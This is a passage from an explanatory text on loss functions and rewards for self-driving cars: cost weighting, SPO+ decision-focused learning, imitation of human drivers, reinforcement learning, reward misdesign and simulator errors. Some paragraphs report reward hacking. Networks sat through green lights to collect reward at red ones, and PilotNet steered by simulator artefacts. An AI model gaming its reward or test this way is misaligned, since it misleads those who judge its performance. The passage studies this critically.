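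Like importance weights, cost weights may have little lasting effect in large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights matter early in training but less and less as the network learns to separate all its training examples. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found a similar but weaker pattern on small photographs. The effect fades because cross-entropy loss is roughly e⁻ᵐ once the correct class leads by m points in the network's output scores. Multiplying this loss by 100 is the same as reducing m by 4.6, which matters when m is 5 but hardly when m is 50. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) showed that weights keep their effect if the loss falls more slowly, for example as a power of m.

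Weighting costly errors too heavily can make results worse. In the tests in *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2022), moderate emphasis on costly errors reduced the total cost at similar accuracy, but too much emphasis raised the total cost above that of ordinary training.

With a cost-weighted loss, engineers set the penalty for each kind of error before training, so they don't have to choose a cut-off afterwards. If the penalties change, they may have to train the network again.

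### Scoring the decision instead of the prediction

A cost table describes the harm of misreading a sign, but the harm depends on what the car does next. Decision-focused learning therefore trains a network on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions, as *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) explains. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, gave this idea a widely used form, the SPO loss:

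ℓ_SPO(ĉ, c) = cᵀw*(ĉ) − z*(c)

Here c contains the true costs of the available actions, and ĉ contains the predicted costs. The decision w*(ĉ) has the lowest predicted cost, and z*(c) is the lowest true cost that any decision could achieve. The loss is therefore the regret, the extra cost of acting on the predicted costs instead of the true ones.

With the costs given earlier, driving past a dirty sign with a 2% chance of being a stop sign costs 20 units on average, and stopping costs 9.8. Predictions of 0.5% and 3.5% are equally far from the true 2%, but the first makes the car drive on, with a regret of 10.2 units, and the second makes it stop, with no regret.

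Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the difference with a choice between two roads. They fitted a straight line to the cost of each road, using 20 data points that followed curves. Ordinary least-squares lines came close to the points but crossed in the wrong place, which led to the wrong choice of road over part of the range. Lines fitted with the SPO loss looked nothing like the data but led to the right choice every time. In tests on larger road networks, the advantage of using the SPO loss generally grew as the type of model became less suited to the data.

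The SPO loss is hard to minimise directly. In the stop-sign example, the regret is 10.2 for every prediction below 0.99% and zero for every prediction above it. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and here the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a substitute loss that has a usable slope and falls as regret falls, as *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes. The best-known one is SPO+, from the same 2017 paper, which *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) also adopts:

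ℓ_SPO+(ĉ, c) = max_w (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw + 2ĉᵀw*(c) − z*(c)

With two actions, this simplifies. If stopping is really better by a units and the prediction makes it look better by â units, the surrogate is a − 2â, or zero if that is negative. For the dirty sign, a is 10.2:

| Predicted chance of a stop sign | Decision | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Drive on | 10.2 | 20.1 |
| 0.98% | Drive on | 10.2 | 10.4 |
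| 1.0% | Stop | 0 | 10.0 |
| 3.5% | Stop | 0 | 0 |

The surrogate is never below the regret. It falls steadily as the prediction rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%, so gradient descent can move a bad prediction across the threshold.

The table assumes that training uses the average costs of 20 and 9.8, but real training pictures have labels. Each picture either shows a stop sign, so that driving on costs 1,000, or doesn't, so that stopping costs 10. Averaged over pictures with a 2% chance of showing a stop sign, the surrogate is

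0.02 · max(0, 1000 − 2â) + 0.98 · max(0, 10 + 2â)

This is lowest at â = −5, which corresponds to a prediction of about 0.5%. Training on SPO+ would therefore lead to a prediction that makes the car drive on. In this example, the car would stop only at signs that are more likely than not to be stop signs.

This result is consistent with the theory. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimising SPO+ also minimises regret if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average, but the costs here take only two values, one rare and very large. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extended the theory and reported good results with SPO+ on classification with unequal costs. Still, a team that cares about rare, serious mistakes should check which decisions its surrogate loss leads to. In this example, the weighted cross-entropy above gives the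 right decision.

Many real planners also contain rules and branches that gradients can't pass through. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, avoid this problem when training a network that predicts where pedestrians will walk. Their method replaces one pedestrian's recorded path with a possible path predicted by the network, runs the car's controller again and uses the change in the steering and speed commands as that pedestrian's weight in the training loss. A pedestrian ahead of the car tends to get a larger weight than one behind it, without anyone writing a rule for this. The method improved driving in a simulated suburb. Like scores based on changes of plan, it measures the size of a change but not how much worse the change makes the driving.

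Other systems make the planner and controller differentiable, so that gradients can flow from the car's motion back to the network. *Beyond Planning* (2026) notes that these systems rely on assumed models of the vehicle, which leave out effects such as delays in the steering and brakes. A network trained this way might learn to brake slightly too late for the real car.

Decision-focused training removes the need to define how close a prediction should be to the truth. But the planner and its cost function shape what the network learns, so a recogniser trained for one planner may not suit another. If the planner stops whether the network gives the dirty sign a 2% or a 90% chance of being a stop sign, the regret is the same, so the network's output may be useless for anything except the decision to stop.

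### Copying human drivers

End-to-end training can work without sign classes. A single network receives camera images, outputs steering or a path, and learns to match recordings of human driving. In an early version of NVIDIA's PilotNet, each training example paired one image from a front camera with the driver's steering at that moment. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) argued that with this approach engineers do not have to predict which parts of an image matter or write down every rule of safe driving in advance.

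To support the first part of this claim, they identified the parts of each image that most influenced the steering, which included lane markings, parked cars and even roadside bushes. Shifting only those parts sideways changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting everything else had much less effect. The network had evidently learned to use these cues although nobody had labelled them.

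Engineers still had to choose the network's layers by trial and error and add altered images that showed the car off course, paired with steering that would bring it back. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test in which a small robot kept drifting off a path after a few tens of metres. It had learned to recover from being too far left or right, but not from pointing in the wrong direction. Once the team had identified the problem, they solved it by adding rotated views. They also had to remove mislabelled examples, which had made the network's predicted path jitter from frame to frame.

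By mid-2020, PilotNet could steer for about 500 km on motorways between human takeovers, not counting places where motorways split or merge. The task was lane-keeping, and in the early road tests the car's cruise control set the speed, so the results don't measure how the network would respond to stop signs.

A network that controls speed as well needs a broader loss. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the loss of TCP, a network for simulated driving. This loss is a weighted sum of errors in the path, the controls and side tasks such as matching the expert's speed, with the weights chosen to balance their contributions. It rewards a correct response to a stop sign only if the expert's driving includes one.

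Recordings also don't always show why a driver stopped. Suppose that at 90% of the recorded stops, the car in front was braking too. A network that brakes only when the car in front does will match those recordings, but it will drive straight through an empty junction where it should stop. *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of causal confusion among the main weaknesses of imitation, along with the lack of negative examples to discourage bad driving.

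End-to-end imitation removes the need to divide signs into 43 classes, but designers must choose which drivers to copy, on which roads, and how much each kind of error counts. If a recorded driver rolls slowly through stop signs, the network lowers its loss by doing the same.

Imitation is now often only the first stage of training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for the second stage, which include learning from a stronger planner, from comparisons between two possible paths, and from rewards. In the published results it collects, the highest success rate on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of short simulated routes, was 73.7%, achieved by TakeVLA, which learns from occasions when a human had to take over. The system with the top score on the first version of NAVSIM, 94.9, succeeded on only 40.5% of Bench2Drive routes.

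### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains the network on rewards for its driving, without requiring it to match a human driver. The network drives, usually in a simulator, and the software records the rewards. Training then makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Many recent systems sample several plans for the same scene and compare each plan's reward with the group average. Suppose a system samples four plans for a car approaching a stop sign, and the car stops in only one. If stopping earns 1 and driving through earns 0, the average is 0.25. The plan to stop earns 0.75 more than the average, so training makes stopping more likely.

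If all four plans drive through, their scores all equal the average and the network learns nothing. Yang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning cannot improve behaviour that never appears among the samples. This is one reason to begin with imitation, which can supply at least some examples of stopping. The network also learns nothing if every plan succeeds, as often happens in routine traffic, so engineers have to find or construct difficult scenes.

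*RAD* (2025) trained a network by trial and error in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, with rewards designed for safety. It kept imitation as a secondary objective so that the driving stayed human-like. The network's collision rate was a third that of networks trained by imitation alone.

RAD-2 uses one network to propose many possible paths and another that learns from rewards which of them turn out well. In closed-loop simulation, its collision rate was 0.234, 56% lower than the 0.533 of a strong planner trained by imitation. Even the lower rate would be disastrous on ordinary roads, so these figures are useful for comparing planners but not for predicting accidents. Gao, Chen and colleagues also tested the system in a real car in city traffic and reported that it felt safer and smoother.

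*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) trained a planner with rewards alone. Earlier rewards for the CARLA simulator added up many terms, and one popular version rewarded the car at every moment for driving at the ideal speed. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a waiting car received the full reward. Since the simulator's lights are red most of the time, some networks learned to sit through a green light to collect more reward at the next red one.

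The replacement pays only for progress along the route:

rₜ = RCₜ · Πpₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor pₜ is 1 if the car obeys a rule such as the speed limit, and lower if it doesn't. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T = 1. A car can earn at most 100 points on a route, so it no longer gains reward by waiting.

With 256 examples per training update, the simple reward led to a driving score of 21, compared with 34 for the older reward. With 1,024 examples per update, the simple reward's score rose to 38, while the older reward's fell to 2 because the network settled into not driving on many routes. Increasing the total training from 10 million to 300 million simulator steps, along with some other changes, raised the simple reward's score from 31 to 64.

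A hand-written planner, PDM-Lite, still scored 73, but it received the type of each upcoming hazard in advance, which no real perception system provides. On the nuPlan simulator, CaRL scored 91.3 when other traffic replayed recorded movements and 90.6 when the traffic reacted to the car, the best results among learned planners. In all these tests the planner received the true state of the scene, so the scores don't measure how well it would handle a misread sign.

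Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to supply the correct action for each scene, but someone still has to write the reward and build the simulator in which the car is trained. The training pictures no longer have sign labels, so the simulator's map and rules must contain the same information. To penalise a missed stop, for instance, they must specify where the car has to stop.

### Errors in published rewards

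Writing a good reward is difficult even for specialists. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all from respected conferences and journals, and examines ten of them in detail, mostly with the original researchers' help.

In 13 of the 19, the reward included hints on how to drive, such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. Such hints, known as reward shaping, can speed up learning, but they can also conflict with good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

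Knox and colleagues then compared a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough detail for the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

The third check was how often a car could crash before a reward rated driving no better than staying parked. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the most cautious would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for such drivers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

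The simple example reward from the beginning does badly on the same check. It gives 10 points for a trip of 12 kilometres in 20 minutes and subtracts 20 for each violation. If a crash halfway carries a penalty of X points, that trip earns 5 − X. Driving breaks even when the car averages 1.2 · X kilometres per crash. If a crash counts as one violation, X is 20, so driving earns more than staying parked even if the car crashes every 25 kilometres. To raise the break-even distance to a million kilometres per crash, X would have to be about 833,000.

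CaRL's reward has a similar problem. A car that crashes halfway scores 49 points (50 for progress minus 1 for the crash), while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small on purpose, because a beginner that loses many points in every crash may learn never to move. This is sensible for training in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They would keep the true reward separate from any training aids and use it for the final test.

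Eight of the ten papers describe how the reward was designed, and in all eight it was by trial and error. The researchers trained a network, watched how it drove, adjusted the reward and trained again. They therefore judged whether the car drove well enough by watching it, and the reward partly recorded that judgement. The 2021 review covers older work, but Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that researchers still usually tune the weights of combined rewards by hand. They warn that the total score can rise because the network has exploited an easy component, even though the driving as a whole has not improved.

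Knox and colleagues propose measuring everything in money, which would put delays and injuries in the same unit and make the trade-offs between them explicit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose 1 in 100 missed stops leads to a collision and 1 in 50 of those collisions is fatal. The deaths alone make a missed stop cost $2,320 on average. If a false stop costs only ten seconds of a passenger's time, at $18 an hour, it costs 5 cents, and the car should stop whenever the chance of a stop sign is above about 0.002%. The threshold would be higher if false stops cause rear-end collisions. People would still have to estimate how often each kind of accident happens.

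### When the simulator is wrong

Even a perfect reward gives misleading results if the simulated world differs from the real one. Gao, Chen and colleagues describe a weakness in each common type of simulator. Simulators built on game engines often simplify how other road users behave. Reconstructions of real streets look realistic but are complex and expensive. Learned world models, which are networks that generate the next scene, are hard to keep consistent over long periods.

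Their own simulator is faster because it doesn't draw images. It takes the features that a network has extracted from a recorded drive, arranged like a map seen from above, and shifts them to match the simulated car's position. This assumes that the road is flat and the car never tilts. A car does tilt when it brakes hard for a stop sign it has read late, so the simulator leaves out one of the situations in which recognition is most likely to suffer. The features also come from a recording, so other road users can't react to what the car does. As a check, the team also tested RAD-2 in a photorealistic simulator, where its collision rate was 0.250, close to the 0.234 in their own. The similar rates are some evidence that leaving out the images does little harm, but weaker evidence that leaving out other drivers' reactions does little harm.

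Training improved PilotNet's results in the simulator but made its real driving worse. NVIDIA's simulator altered recorded video to show what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. For years, better results in the simulator had meant better driving on the road. In mid-2019, the distance PilotNet drove between failures in the simulator kept growing, while the real car became less stable.

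Networks trained only to keep to their lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator, which was the first clue that something was wrong. The altered images contained small distortions, some too subtle for people to see, that revealed where the human driver had gone, and the networks had learned to steer to minimise them. The engineers had not used reinforcement learning, but they had optimised for the simulator score themselves by repeatedly keeping whatever changes raised it.

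Bojarski, Chen and colleagues measured the problem by having a person drive the same motorway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that steers by the road should keep the same position in the lane in simulations of both drives. If the person drove one metre off centre and the network followed by half a metre each time, it scored 50%. Many networks scored above that. They then trained on lane centres that people had marked by hand instead of the paths drivers had taken, although the system had been designed to avoid handmade labels. The change brought the score below 5% and restored good driving on the road.

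Tests on real roads are the obvious way to find such errors, but Yang and colleagues found few such tests, and these used different cars, sensors, routes and measures. They argue that a training simulator should above all reproduce whatever affects the reward, such as collisions, violations and the reactions of other drivers, and that realistic pictures matter less.

### Separate parts or joint training?

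Supporters of separate parts can argue that engineers can specify and test a recogniser with a defined output. If the recogniser is required to miss at most 1 in 5,000 stop signs, they can check this on 15,000 signs without involving the planner, and the result remains valid when the planner changes. Guan and colleagues agree that separate parts have clear objectives and that their failures are relatively easy to trace. Waymo, for example, traced its first school-bus problem to a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. If a single network had driven past the buses, engineers might have struggled to find the cause.

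The argument for joint training is that when parts are trained separately, people have to decide in advance what each part passes on, and they may leave out something important. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues argue that handmade interfaces limit performance for this reason. A recogniser might output a 40% chance of a stop sign without indicating whether the uncertainty comes from dirt or from a road worker turning the sign around, and a planner would need to treat these cases differently. Separate objectives also waste effort, as when a detector keeps improving on distant objects that hardly affect the driving. The school-bus problem also supports joint training, because it arose between two parts when one of them changed. Joint training could have adjusted both, but only if the data or the simulator had included stopped school buses.

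These results don't settle the argument. RAD and RAD-2 show that training with rewards improves on imitation, but both compare learned planners only with each other. CaRL did worse than a hand-written planner that had extra information, and neither of those planners had to recognise anything. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same cameras, roads and computing power, and would count missed stop signs as well as collisions.

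Many current systems combine the two approaches. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if its parts learn together for the sake of the final plan, even if it also produces intermediate results that people can read. UniAD, for example, detects and tracks road users and maps the road, but organises this work around planning. *FocusDrive* (2026) names a relevant object and points to its place in the image before it writes out a plan and a path. A team could keep a sign output in the same way by training on

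L = L_drive + λ · L_sign

where L_sign is the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled signs. The sign classes and labels are then back, along with a new weight, λ, that someone has to choose. If λ is too small, the sign output becomes unreliable. If it is too large, the network may devote effort to signs that don't affect its driving.

A readable sign output is useful for safety only if the plan depends on it. Suppose the output misses 1 in 5,000 stop signs, but the car drives on at 1 in 100 of the signs that the output reports correctly. The car then fails to stop at about 1% of stop signs, about 50 times the miss rate measured by testing the output alone. Engineers can check whether the plan depends on the output by changing it from "stop" to "no sign" in a simulation. If the car stops anyway, the information is reaching the plan by another route, and tests of the sign output are poor evidence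 of how the car will behave. Some developers address the mismatch in training. Yang and colleagues cite Alpamayo-R1, whose reward penalises explanations that don't match the action, since a correct action with a mismatched explanation may be right only by accident.

A team can also add a fixed rule after the network that makes the car brake whenever the sign output exceeds the 1% threshold, overriding the learned plan if necessary. This guarantees a response that engineers can specify and test, and leaves the learned planner to handle situations no rule covers. The rule depends on calibrated probabilities, so the team would have to keep L_sign as plain cross-entropy and test the output's calibration near 1%, where examples are scarce. The rule would also make the car stop at some signs where a better-informed plan would rightly have kept it moving, such as a stop sign printed on an advertisement.
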